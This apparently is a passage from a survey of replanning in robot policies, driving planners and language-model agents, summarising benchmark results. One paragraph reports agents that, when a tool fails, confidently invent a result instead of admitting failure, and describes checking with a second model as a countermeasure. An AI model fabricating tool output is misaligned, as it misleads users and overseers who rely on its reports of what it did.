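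The value of a short horizon also depends on whether the robot waits for the next chunk. Suppose computing a chunk takes 0.2 seconds and the robot carries out 20 actions per second. If it stops to compute after every 5 actions, it stands still 44% of the time, compared with 21% if it stops after every 15. A robot that computes the next chunk while moving avoids these pauses. With 10 actions per chunk on the conveyor, policies that paused succeeded in 20% of trials, while methods that computed during movement succeeded in 60% to 75%.

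Joining the chunks of actions smoothly helped more than speeding up the computation. Real-time chunking did as well as a method with a shorter delay, and the best method, ABPolicy, represents each chunk as a smooth curve that continues the previous one. On the fastest belt, raising the rate from 20 to 30 actions per second increased ABPolicy's success from 13% to 93%, because the cube moved less while the robot carried out each chunk. Each percentage comes from 15 trials, so only large differences are meaningful.

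Some developers tune the execution horizon separately for each kind of task. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, did this for four types of garment, and the system came first among 62 teams in the online round of a folding competition. Larchenko tuned five other settings at the same time and ran no controlled comparison, so we don't know how much the horizon contributed.

### Changes that arrive while the robot is moving

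A robot in the middle of a chunk may be following a plan for a scene that no longer exists. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, separated the harm done by the changed scene from the effect of meeting the change mid-motion. The benchmark builds on CALVIN, in which a simulated arm carries out five instructions in a row. Each case has three runs, which are identical until the affected instruction begins. The table gives the average success of ten policies on that instruction:

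| Run | What happens | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing changes | 69.9% |
| Pre | The change is in place when the instruction begins | 60.5% |
| Mid | The same change arrives while the robot is moving | 63.0% |

Changes did slightly less harm when they arrived mid-motion than when they were present from the start, but the difference depended on the type of change. Changes to what the robot saw, such as sensor noise or a shifted camera, did 5.4 points less harm mid-motion. For physical changes, such as a moved block or a push on the arm, timing had no detectable effect (estimated difference −0.6 points, 95% confidence interval −2.2 to +0.9).

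To find out why, Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but kept the changed camera view. Every policy then did worse than in the Mid run. A robot that is already partway through has less of the task left to complete with a poor view.

The queued actions sometimes helped too. When Pakdamansavoji deleted the actions planned from the clear view, X-VLA, which carries out 20 actions per chunk, lost most of its advantage, but three other policies kept most of theirs. The effects were only a few points, about as large as the differences between training runs of the same policy.

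Changes hurt policies that replanned at every step about as much as those that replanned less often. The four that replanned at every step lost 4.4 to 9.9 points between Base and Mid, and the six that carried out 5 to 20 actions per chunk lost 4.6 to 9.8. In an exploratory analysis of failures after a block moved, only 27 of 150 failed attempts passed through the block's old position, so most did not fail by reaching for it there.

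A revised instruction was the only change that clearly did more harm when it came mid-motion, by 9.4 points in a small exploratory set. An old action chunk can still be useful after the view gets worse, but it may lead the wrong way once the goal has changed.

### Stopping where predicted futures diverge

A fixed execution horizon makes a robot follow every plan for the same length of time, although it can safely follow one for longer when carrying an object across open space than when lining up a peg with a hole. The simplest adaptive methods shorten the horizon when the policy's candidate actions vary a lot. Li, Han and colleagues found that one such method never beat the best fixed horizon. Candidates also vary when several routes are equally good, and a new image doesn't help the policy choose between them. They can be nearly identical just before an object moves away and the robot needs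 a new plan.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, compare the consequences of the candidates instead. Their method, CA3C, predicts these consequences with a world model:

1. The policy draws three candidate chunks.
2. The world model predicts the future scenes for each. It uses the same random numbers for all three, so that differences come mainly from the actions.
3. For each future step $k$, the method computes $U_k = D_k / M_k$. Here $D_k$ is the average squared distance of the three predictions from their mean, and $M_k$ is their average squared distance from the present scene.
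4. It tests whether a line with an upward bend fits the values of $U_k$ enough better than a straight line to justify the extra complexity.
5. If so, the robot stops at the bend and replans. Otherwise it carries out as much of the chunk as it can. In the experiments, this meant between 4 and 10 actions.
6. It follows the candidate whose predicted future is closest to the mean.

Suppose the candidates move a gripper by 9, 10 and 11 centimetres in the first four steps. Then $U_4$ is $0.67/100.67$, or 0.7%. If they have moved it by 12, 20 and 28 centimetres after eight steps, $U_8$ is 9.6%. The disagreement has grown much faster than their average movement, which suggests stopping before step eight. CA3C makes this comparison on compressed images rather than positions.

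On 24 simulated tasks with changed layouts or starting positions, the method raised the success rates of three policies from 45.8% to 79.0%, 67.9% to 77.7%, and 88.1% to 93.5%. On two real-world tasks, it raised another policy's success rate from 67% to 72%.

Much of the gain may come from carrying out more actions from each chunk. The policy that rose to 93.5% normally carried out five actions per chunk. With a fixed horizon of eight or ten, it reached 92.9% without CA3C, and the 0.6-point difference is too small to mean much in tests of this size. CA3C chose the full ten actions in about two thirds of its decisions. It may still save developers from searching for the right fixed horizon, but it has to run the world model before every chunk, and the delay could be a problem on a moving conveyor.

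CA3C also doesn't prevent a change of route between chunks. Suppose two candidates take the two-route robot right and one takes it left, all in straight lines. The disagreement is a constant share of the movement, so there is no bend, and the robot follows a right-hand chunk as far as it can. It then draws three new candidates, and two of them may go left. Because CA3C chooses the candidate closest to the mean, it can also pick a bad route. If one candidate goes right, one goes left and one goes straight at the block, it picks the one that goes at the block.

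### Consistent paths in driving

Planners that turn a car's camera images directly into a path have a similar problem. Many propose several paths for each new image and follow the one with the highest score, so a small change in the scores can turn the wheel towards a different path. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, introduced momentum-aware driving, or MomAD, to reduce these swings. It has two main stages:

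1. Compare each candidate with the previous path and select the closest. The measure is the *Hausdorff distance*, the farthest that any point on one path lies from the other path.
2. Combine the network's internal description of this candidate with descriptions from earlier images, and predict the final path from the result.

For the two-route robot, the Hausdorff distance between the right-hand and left-hand routes is almost two metres, while a route shifted sideways by five centimetres is at most five centimetres from the original. The first stage therefore favours small corrections over switching sides, and the second can still adjust the path to the latest image.

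Song and colleagues also measured how far apart successive planned paths are over the period they both cover. On turns from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, MomAD reduced this distance by 0.97 metres, or about a third, for paths six seconds long. The collision rate fell by 26%. In such tests the car follows the recorded drive whatever the planner proposes, so the planner's output never affects the situations it is tested on later. In the simulator Bench2Drive, where the planner controls the car, adding MomAD to an existing planner raised the share of completed routes from 15.0% to 17.4%.

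BridgeAD, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, uses the old plan in more detail. It divides a plan into future time steps, so that each part of the old plan informs the part of the new one that covers the same moment. Later that year, Cao and colleagues added consistency to the scoring of the driving benchmark NAVSIM v2. Its "extended comfort" measure compares acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning between plans from successive images. A planner that causes a collision with another road user scores zero for that scene, however consistent its plans are.

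### When the old plan was wrong

Any method that ties a new plan to the old one can preserve the old one's mistakes. Suppose a camera fault hides the block for a moment and the two-route robot plans to drive straight on. In the next image the block is visible, and the new chunk steers 11 degrees right. Averaging the two gives 5.5 degrees, and the robot still hits the block. Real-time chunking would pull the new chunk towards the straight path, and bidirectional decoding would favour candidates close to that path.

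The new chunk can replace every action in the old one except those the robot will carry out during the computation, which are fixed. If the rest of the old chunk fails a check against the latest image, the algorithm should stop biasing the new chunk towards it. If even the fixed actions are dangerous, the robot can brake.

A policy that repeats the same error in every chunk has an inter-chunk consistency error of zero, so a consistency score can't detect the mistake. In the Tempe crash, the Uber system did not plan to avoid the pedestrian until 1.5 seconds before impact. A better system would have changed its plan abruptly several seconds earlier, and a measure of path consistency would have penalized that change.

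A planner can avoid this conflict by first discarding candidates that fail a safety check or no longer serve the goal, and only then using consistency to choose among the rest. If a pedestrian steps into the car's lane, the safety check removes the path that continues straight ahead, however closely it matches the previous path.

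## When language-model agents replan and how well they do it

A language-model agent pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database or a booking service. After each call, the software around the model adds the result to the model's *context*, the text it receives as input, and the model writes the next action. The plan, if there is one, is usually a few sentences in the same context. Nothing forces the model to follow them, so an agent can drift from its plan without writing a new one.

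### Five ways to schedule planning

Developers use five main designs. The table shows them for an agent that is booking a trip.

| Design | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at every step | Reasons afresh before each booking | Uses a lot of computation and may keep changing its mind |
| Plan, then execute | Lists all the bookings, then makes them | Carries on with the list after an airline cancels a flight |
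| Fixed intervals | Revises the list after every four bookings | Often revises too early or too late |
| On failure | Revises the list when a booking fails | Misses problems that produce no error message |
| Learned choice | Decides before each booking whether to revise the list | Needs training |

The best-known version of the first design is ReAct (2022), in which the model writes brief reasoning before every action. Software frameworks often add a response to failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance for the model, and an OpenAI function that turns the error into a message and lets the model decide what to do next.

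### How often to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, compared planning frequencies in two text-based games. In Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. In the other game, it searches for a target in a network and can see only the nearby part. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, played 100 games on each schedule. These are its results in Crafter, where a token is a word or part of one:

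| When the agent plans | Average reward | Tokens written per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step took more than three times as much text as planning every four steps, and it lost most of the benefit. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step went back most often to the place it had just left. This thrashing made it reach its target less often. An agent that never planned also turned back a lot, and a moderate planning schedule worked best.

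The best replanning interval depends on the model and the task. Llama 3.1 8B did worse in Crafter the more often it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network search with no plan or a single plan at the start. All three models are now old, so replanning every four steps isn't a recommendation.

Paglieri and colleagues divide the cost of planning into computation, delay and instability. They describe the cost of instability as proportional to

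$$f\,(1 - Q),$$

where $f$ is how often the agent plans and $Q$ is the average quality of its plans, from 0 to 1. By this formula, an agent that plans at every step with a quality of 0.9 is as unstable as one that plans at every fourth step with a quality of 0.6. The formula is only conceptual, and they did not fit it to their data. Delay cost nothing in their experiments because both games wait for the player.

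### Training a model to choose when to plan

When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never. They therefore trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages:

1. The 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter. It planned every 2 to 12 steps, with a different interval in each game, and 16 differently worded requests produced different styles of plan. The small model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions.
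2. The small model then played the game itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever led to more reward.

| Training | Reward if it never plans | Reward if it chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Without examples to imitate, the agent did worse when it had the option to plan. With both stages, the small model wrote 85% less text than the 70B model did on its best schedule and scored slightly higher, though the difference in reward is too small to mean much. As training went on, the agent planned less often and followed each plan for longer.

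Paglieri and colleagues used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge the trained agent's plans. By its judgments, the agent completed 20% of them within 15 steps and had a good reason to replace another 41%, such as the arrival of a monster. The agent neither finished the other 39% in time nor had a clear reason to drop them.

### Triggers based on confidence and surprise

An agent can also replan when its predictions start to fail. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, tested such a trigger in a version of the game Battleship with unreliable feedback. Their program calculates its confidence as

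$$c = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\bar e_{\text{pred}} + \bar e_{\text{cal}}),$$

where the two terms are running averages of its prediction error and its calibration error, which measures how far its probabilities are from what happens. Average errors of 0.4 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.7. The program revises its strategy only if four conditions hold:

- Confidence is below a threshold, normally 0.72.
- It has been low for at least two turns in a row.
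- The pause of three turns after the last revision is over.
- A simulated preview predicts an improvement of at least 0.01.

The second condition filters out brief noise, the third sets a dwell time, and the fourth sets a switching margin. In one version, a small language model wrote the revisions. Jung and Son set the confidence threshold to 1.0 for this test, so the first condition almost always held, but the other conditions still limited the model to 4.3% of turns.

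The revisions did not help. The agent won 29 of 54 games with revisions from the language model, 30 with revisions from a fixed list, and 31 with revisions switched off, differences that could easily be due to chance. A simpler planner without the confidence mechanism won 40. The experiment shows that a trigger can make revisions rare without making them good.

An agent that works with a partner can instead watch for surprising behaviour from the partner. A standard measure of surprise is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent had assigned to the partner's action. If the agent was 80% sure that its partner would fetch the van, and the partner does, the surprise is 0.3. An action with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 4.3, which would trigger replanning if the threshold were 4.

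A raw surprise threshold causes false alarms when the partner has many equally good options. If the partner chooses freely among 16 actions, each one gives a surprise of 4, although nothing is wrong. The agent can correct for this by subtracting the average surprise it expected, also 4 here. It should then check whether its plan depends on what the partner did. If the partner takes a van that the agent doesn't need, the agent can keep its plan.

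### Whether a written plan keeps its influence

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested how long a plan in the context keeps affecting the model. They asked Llama 3.1 70B for a plan early in a simulated household task and recorded the model's internal state before each later action. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the plan or the request for it, and compared the states from the two runs on a scale where 0 means they point in the same direction.

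The difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, and from 0.382 to 0.068 in the 8B version of the model. The replayed history includes an action that already follows the plan and reasoning that may repeat parts of it, which makes the two versions more alike, so the drop doesn't show that the model failed to retain the plan. Removing the plan also shortens the text, which can itself alter the model's internal state. In Qwen3 32B, the difference grew over time.

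In a separate test, Mehta and Datta measured what happens when software shortens the history to save space. Llama 3.1 70B attempted household tasks 150 times with each version:

| What stays in the context | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| The instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

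Keeping the plan made no clear difference, probably because the agent had lost its record of what it had seen and done. A step like "Put the mug in the cupboard" doesn't help an agent that no longer knows where the mug is. PLANEX avoided this problem by keeping the necessary facts in its kernels. Mehta and Datta similarly recommend keeping the goal, constraints, important results and unfinished subgoals along with the plan.

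### Revising a trip after a cancellation

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of replanning and repair. The researchers took complete itineraries that a traveller had accepted and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. In 500 cases, one item became unavailable. A valid new itinerary existed in 375 of these, and in the other 125 the correct answer was that the request had become impossible. In another 200 cases, all solvable, two or three items became unavailable at once.

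They compared three methods:

1. **Full replanning.** A language model extracts the traveller's requirements in a single call, and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary. The solver ignores the old one.
2. **Hierarchical repair.** The HTN repair program IPyHOPPER fixes the broken part of the old itinerary without a language model.
3. **Local editing.** A language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary. It gets one more round of edits than there are disruptions.

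In the table, an edit is a change to one item, such as the hotel in a city. Each pair of numbers gives the result for single disruptions first and for compound disruptions second. The last two columns include only successful repairs.

| Method | Language model | Success | Edits | Itinerary preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% / 93.0% | 6.6 / 9.1 | 65% / 57% |
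| Full replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% / 85.5% | 6.6 / 9.1 | 65% / 57% |
| Full replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% / 84.0% | 6.6 / 9.0 | 65% / 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 96.8% / 89.0% | 1.0 / 2.2 | 93% / 87% |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% / 67.0% | 1.0 / 2.1 | 93% / 86% |
| Local editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% / 75.5% | 1.0 / 2.2 | 92% / 87% |
| Local editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% / 67.0% | 1.0 / 2.2 | 92% / 86% |

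On single disruptions, the best full replanner and hierarchical repair differed by one case out of 500, but the full replanner changed far more. It averaged 6.8 edits where one was enough on the 346 trips that both methods repaired, so harder cases don't explain the difference. A solver that penalized plan distance, as Resa does, would probably have changed less, so the extra edits come from this version of replanning rather than from replanning in general.

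On compound disruptions, the best full replanner fixed 186 trips and hierarchical repair fixed 178. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and every edit counts equally against a plan, the replanner's eight extra successes justify its extra edits only when one valid trip outweighs about 160 edits.

The two methods can also be combined. Both succeeded on 167 of the 200 compound cases, and at least one succeeded on 197. A system that tried repair first and replanned only if repair failed could have reached 98.5%, provided that it recognised when repair had failed. The threshold model for repair and replanning leaves out this option because it assumes that the agent knows what each method will achieve.

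Hierarchical repair usually took about two seconds, but it averaged 20 seconds on compound disruptions because it reached the five-minute limit in 12 cases. Local editing with Gemini used about 68,000 tokens per compound case, compared with 1,600 for full replanning. Local editing makes small changes, but the model has to work through the whole itinerary to find them.

Whether an agent recognised an impossible request depended on the combination of model and method. DeepSeek refused 85 of the 125 impossible requests with full replanning and all 125 with local editing.

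Yuan and colleagues generated the disruptions artificially and presented compound ones all at once, whereas real cancellations often arrive one after another. All the impossible cases involved a conflict over a required hotel. The methods also received different feedback, lists of alternatives and limits on computation, so the scope of the revision may not explain all of the differences in their results. The language models were recent but came from their makers' smaller and faster lines.

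### Undoing only part of the work

In the travel study, nobody had left home yet. An agent that has already carried out part of its plan may also have to undo things. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes the request while the agent is working. They sort actions into four classes:

- Some actions, such as looking up a flight, change nothing.
- Others, such as creating a file, are exactly reversible.
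- The agent can compensate for some actions at a cost, for example by cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Some are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

When the request changes, the method looks for the earliest action in the last two classes that conflicts with the new request. The agent keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and then replans the rest. For example, if the agent has booked a flight, then a hotel, then museum tickets, and the user asks for a different hotel, it keeps the flight, cancels the hotel and the tickets, and replans from there.

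Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the best point to go back to, if going back further never costs less. Stopping any later would leave the conflict in place. But the proof covers only methods that undo everything after a chosen point. In the example, the user still wants the museum tickets, and a repair program that records which steps depend on each other could have kept them.

In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, using simulated tools, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of starting again, and the agent discarded about a fifteenth as many completed steps. No method can recall an email that someone has already read, so an agent that expects its instructions to change should leave irreversible actions until late in the plan.

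### Recovering when a tool fails

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze to test how agents respond when a tool stops working. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds. The table gives the average recovery rate of nine models after a warning that tools might fail:

| Fault | Example | Right response | Recovery |
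|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | A request times out once | Try again | 81% |
| Permanent error | The tool is never available | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| Temporary wrong data | One reply gives a stock of −5 items | Ask again | 28% |
| Permanent wrong data | Every reply gives a stock of −5 items | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 18% |

The models did well when the tool reported an error and trying again was enough. They did badly when the reply looked normal but its content was wrong, since nothing then prompted them to replan. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked and 6% when one reply contained wrong data. With wrong data, the warning raised its completion rate from 6% to 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7% to 43%. Zhu and colleagues gave the warning only in tasks with faults, so their results don't show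 whether it would also make agents distrust correct data.

Larger models recovered slightly better. Among six openly available models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in ordinary success and 5 points in recovery. These estimates are rough because they come from only six models, made by different developers. The test also included GPT-5.5. The strongest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones, so the recovery rates may be out of date.

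*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that the models it tested retried the same tool after a first failed call in 44% to 76% of cases and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. They did much better when told what was wrong, so the main difficulty seems to be diagnosing the error. Retrying is sometimes correct, so *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates faults that a retry will fix from those that require another tool or have no solution.

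Some agents give up too soon. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that GPT-5, now an older model, often treated temporary errors as permanent and ended the task.

Agents can also hide a failure by making up an answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with a fault and confidently invented a result in 6% to 26%. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents invented results most often when a tool returned only part of the data, and usually admitted failure when a tool refused access outright. Using a second model to check the agent's statements against the tools' output made invented results less common.

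### Good plans that an agent cannot carry out

Replanning doesn't help much if the agent can't carry out the new plan either. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave GPT-5 nano, a small model, 104 tasks on live websites and plans based on notes by human experts. The model completed only 36% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the web addresses it tried to open did not exist. Two other small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse.

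When a step kept failing, the agent could revise its plan once. It first judged whether the old plan was worth saving, then either continued from the last successful step or started over. This revision substantially raised the success rate, even though the new plans were less like the experts' plans than the original ones. The agent had explored the site by then, so its new plan fitted what was there.

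### When another repair does harm

Many agents check a plan or an answer, repair it if the check fails, and repeat. Both the check and the repair can go wrong. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for when to stop. Let $b$ be the probability that the current answer is already correct, $\alpha$ the probability that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and $\beta$ the probability that it breaks a correct one. One more repair changes the probability of a correct answer by

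$$(1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta,$$

which is positive only if $b$ is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If a repair fixes 40% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of correct ones, the agent should stop once it is 80% sure. Wu and colleagues measured limits from 29% to 95% in different settings, so no single confidence threshold suits them all.

Their agent estimates $b$ by checking each answer eight times. They also tested a simpler rule, which keeps the current answer unless a new one passes at least five more of the eight checks. This is a switching margin, and a large one, because an answer that has passed four checks can never lose its place. The table gives the share of correct final answers to school mathematics problems:

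| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, suitable prompt | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, mismatched prompt | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, mismatched prompt | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

With a suitable prompt, repeated repair was the best choice. The mismatched prompts were designed to make repairs harmful, and with them five rounds of repair turned most of the correct answers into wrong ones. A better checker didn't prevent this when the agent carried out all five repairs regardless of the check results. The stopping rule failed with Llama because Llama's checks passed wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, so the agent couldn't estimate $b$. The margin still worked, although it gave up about half of the possible gain in the first setting.

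These are small models from 2024, and the collapses occurred in settings designed to cause them. A current model may break far fewer correct answers, but the formula still applies.

### Telling a change of wording from chance

An agent's plan can also change because someone phrases the request differently, or because of an irrelevant detail, such as the order in which a website lists two hotels. Anyone measuring this has to allow for chance, because most language models sample their output at random. Mehta and Datta cite studies in which agents given identical input took different paths early on.

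Suppose an agent chooses hotel A in 60% of runs with the original request and in 90% with a reworded one. Two runs with different wording then disagree 42% of the time. Two runs with the same wording also disagree, 48% of the time for the original request and 18% for the reworded one. The right baseline is the average of these two figures, 33%, so the rewording accounts for only 9 percentage points of the disagreement. For longer plans, the tester can make the same comparison with plan distance.

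ToolMaze offers a rough version of such a comparison, based on success rather than on the plans. The warning appeared only in tasks with faults, so the two sets of runs without faults used the same prompt. Their success rates differ by 0.75 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success after temporary errors by 26.5 points, far more than chance would explain. But the warning contains useful advice, so this increase doesn't measure the effect of an irrelevant change.

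Setting a model to always choose its most probable output removes most of the randomness, but it can make the plan more sensitive to wording. If a rewording lowers the probability of choosing hotel A over hotel B from 51% to 49%, an agent that samples will choose A slightly less often, while an agent that always takes the likelier option will switch from always choosing A to always choosing B. A fixed tie-break wouldn't prevent this, since the options aren't tied under either wording.
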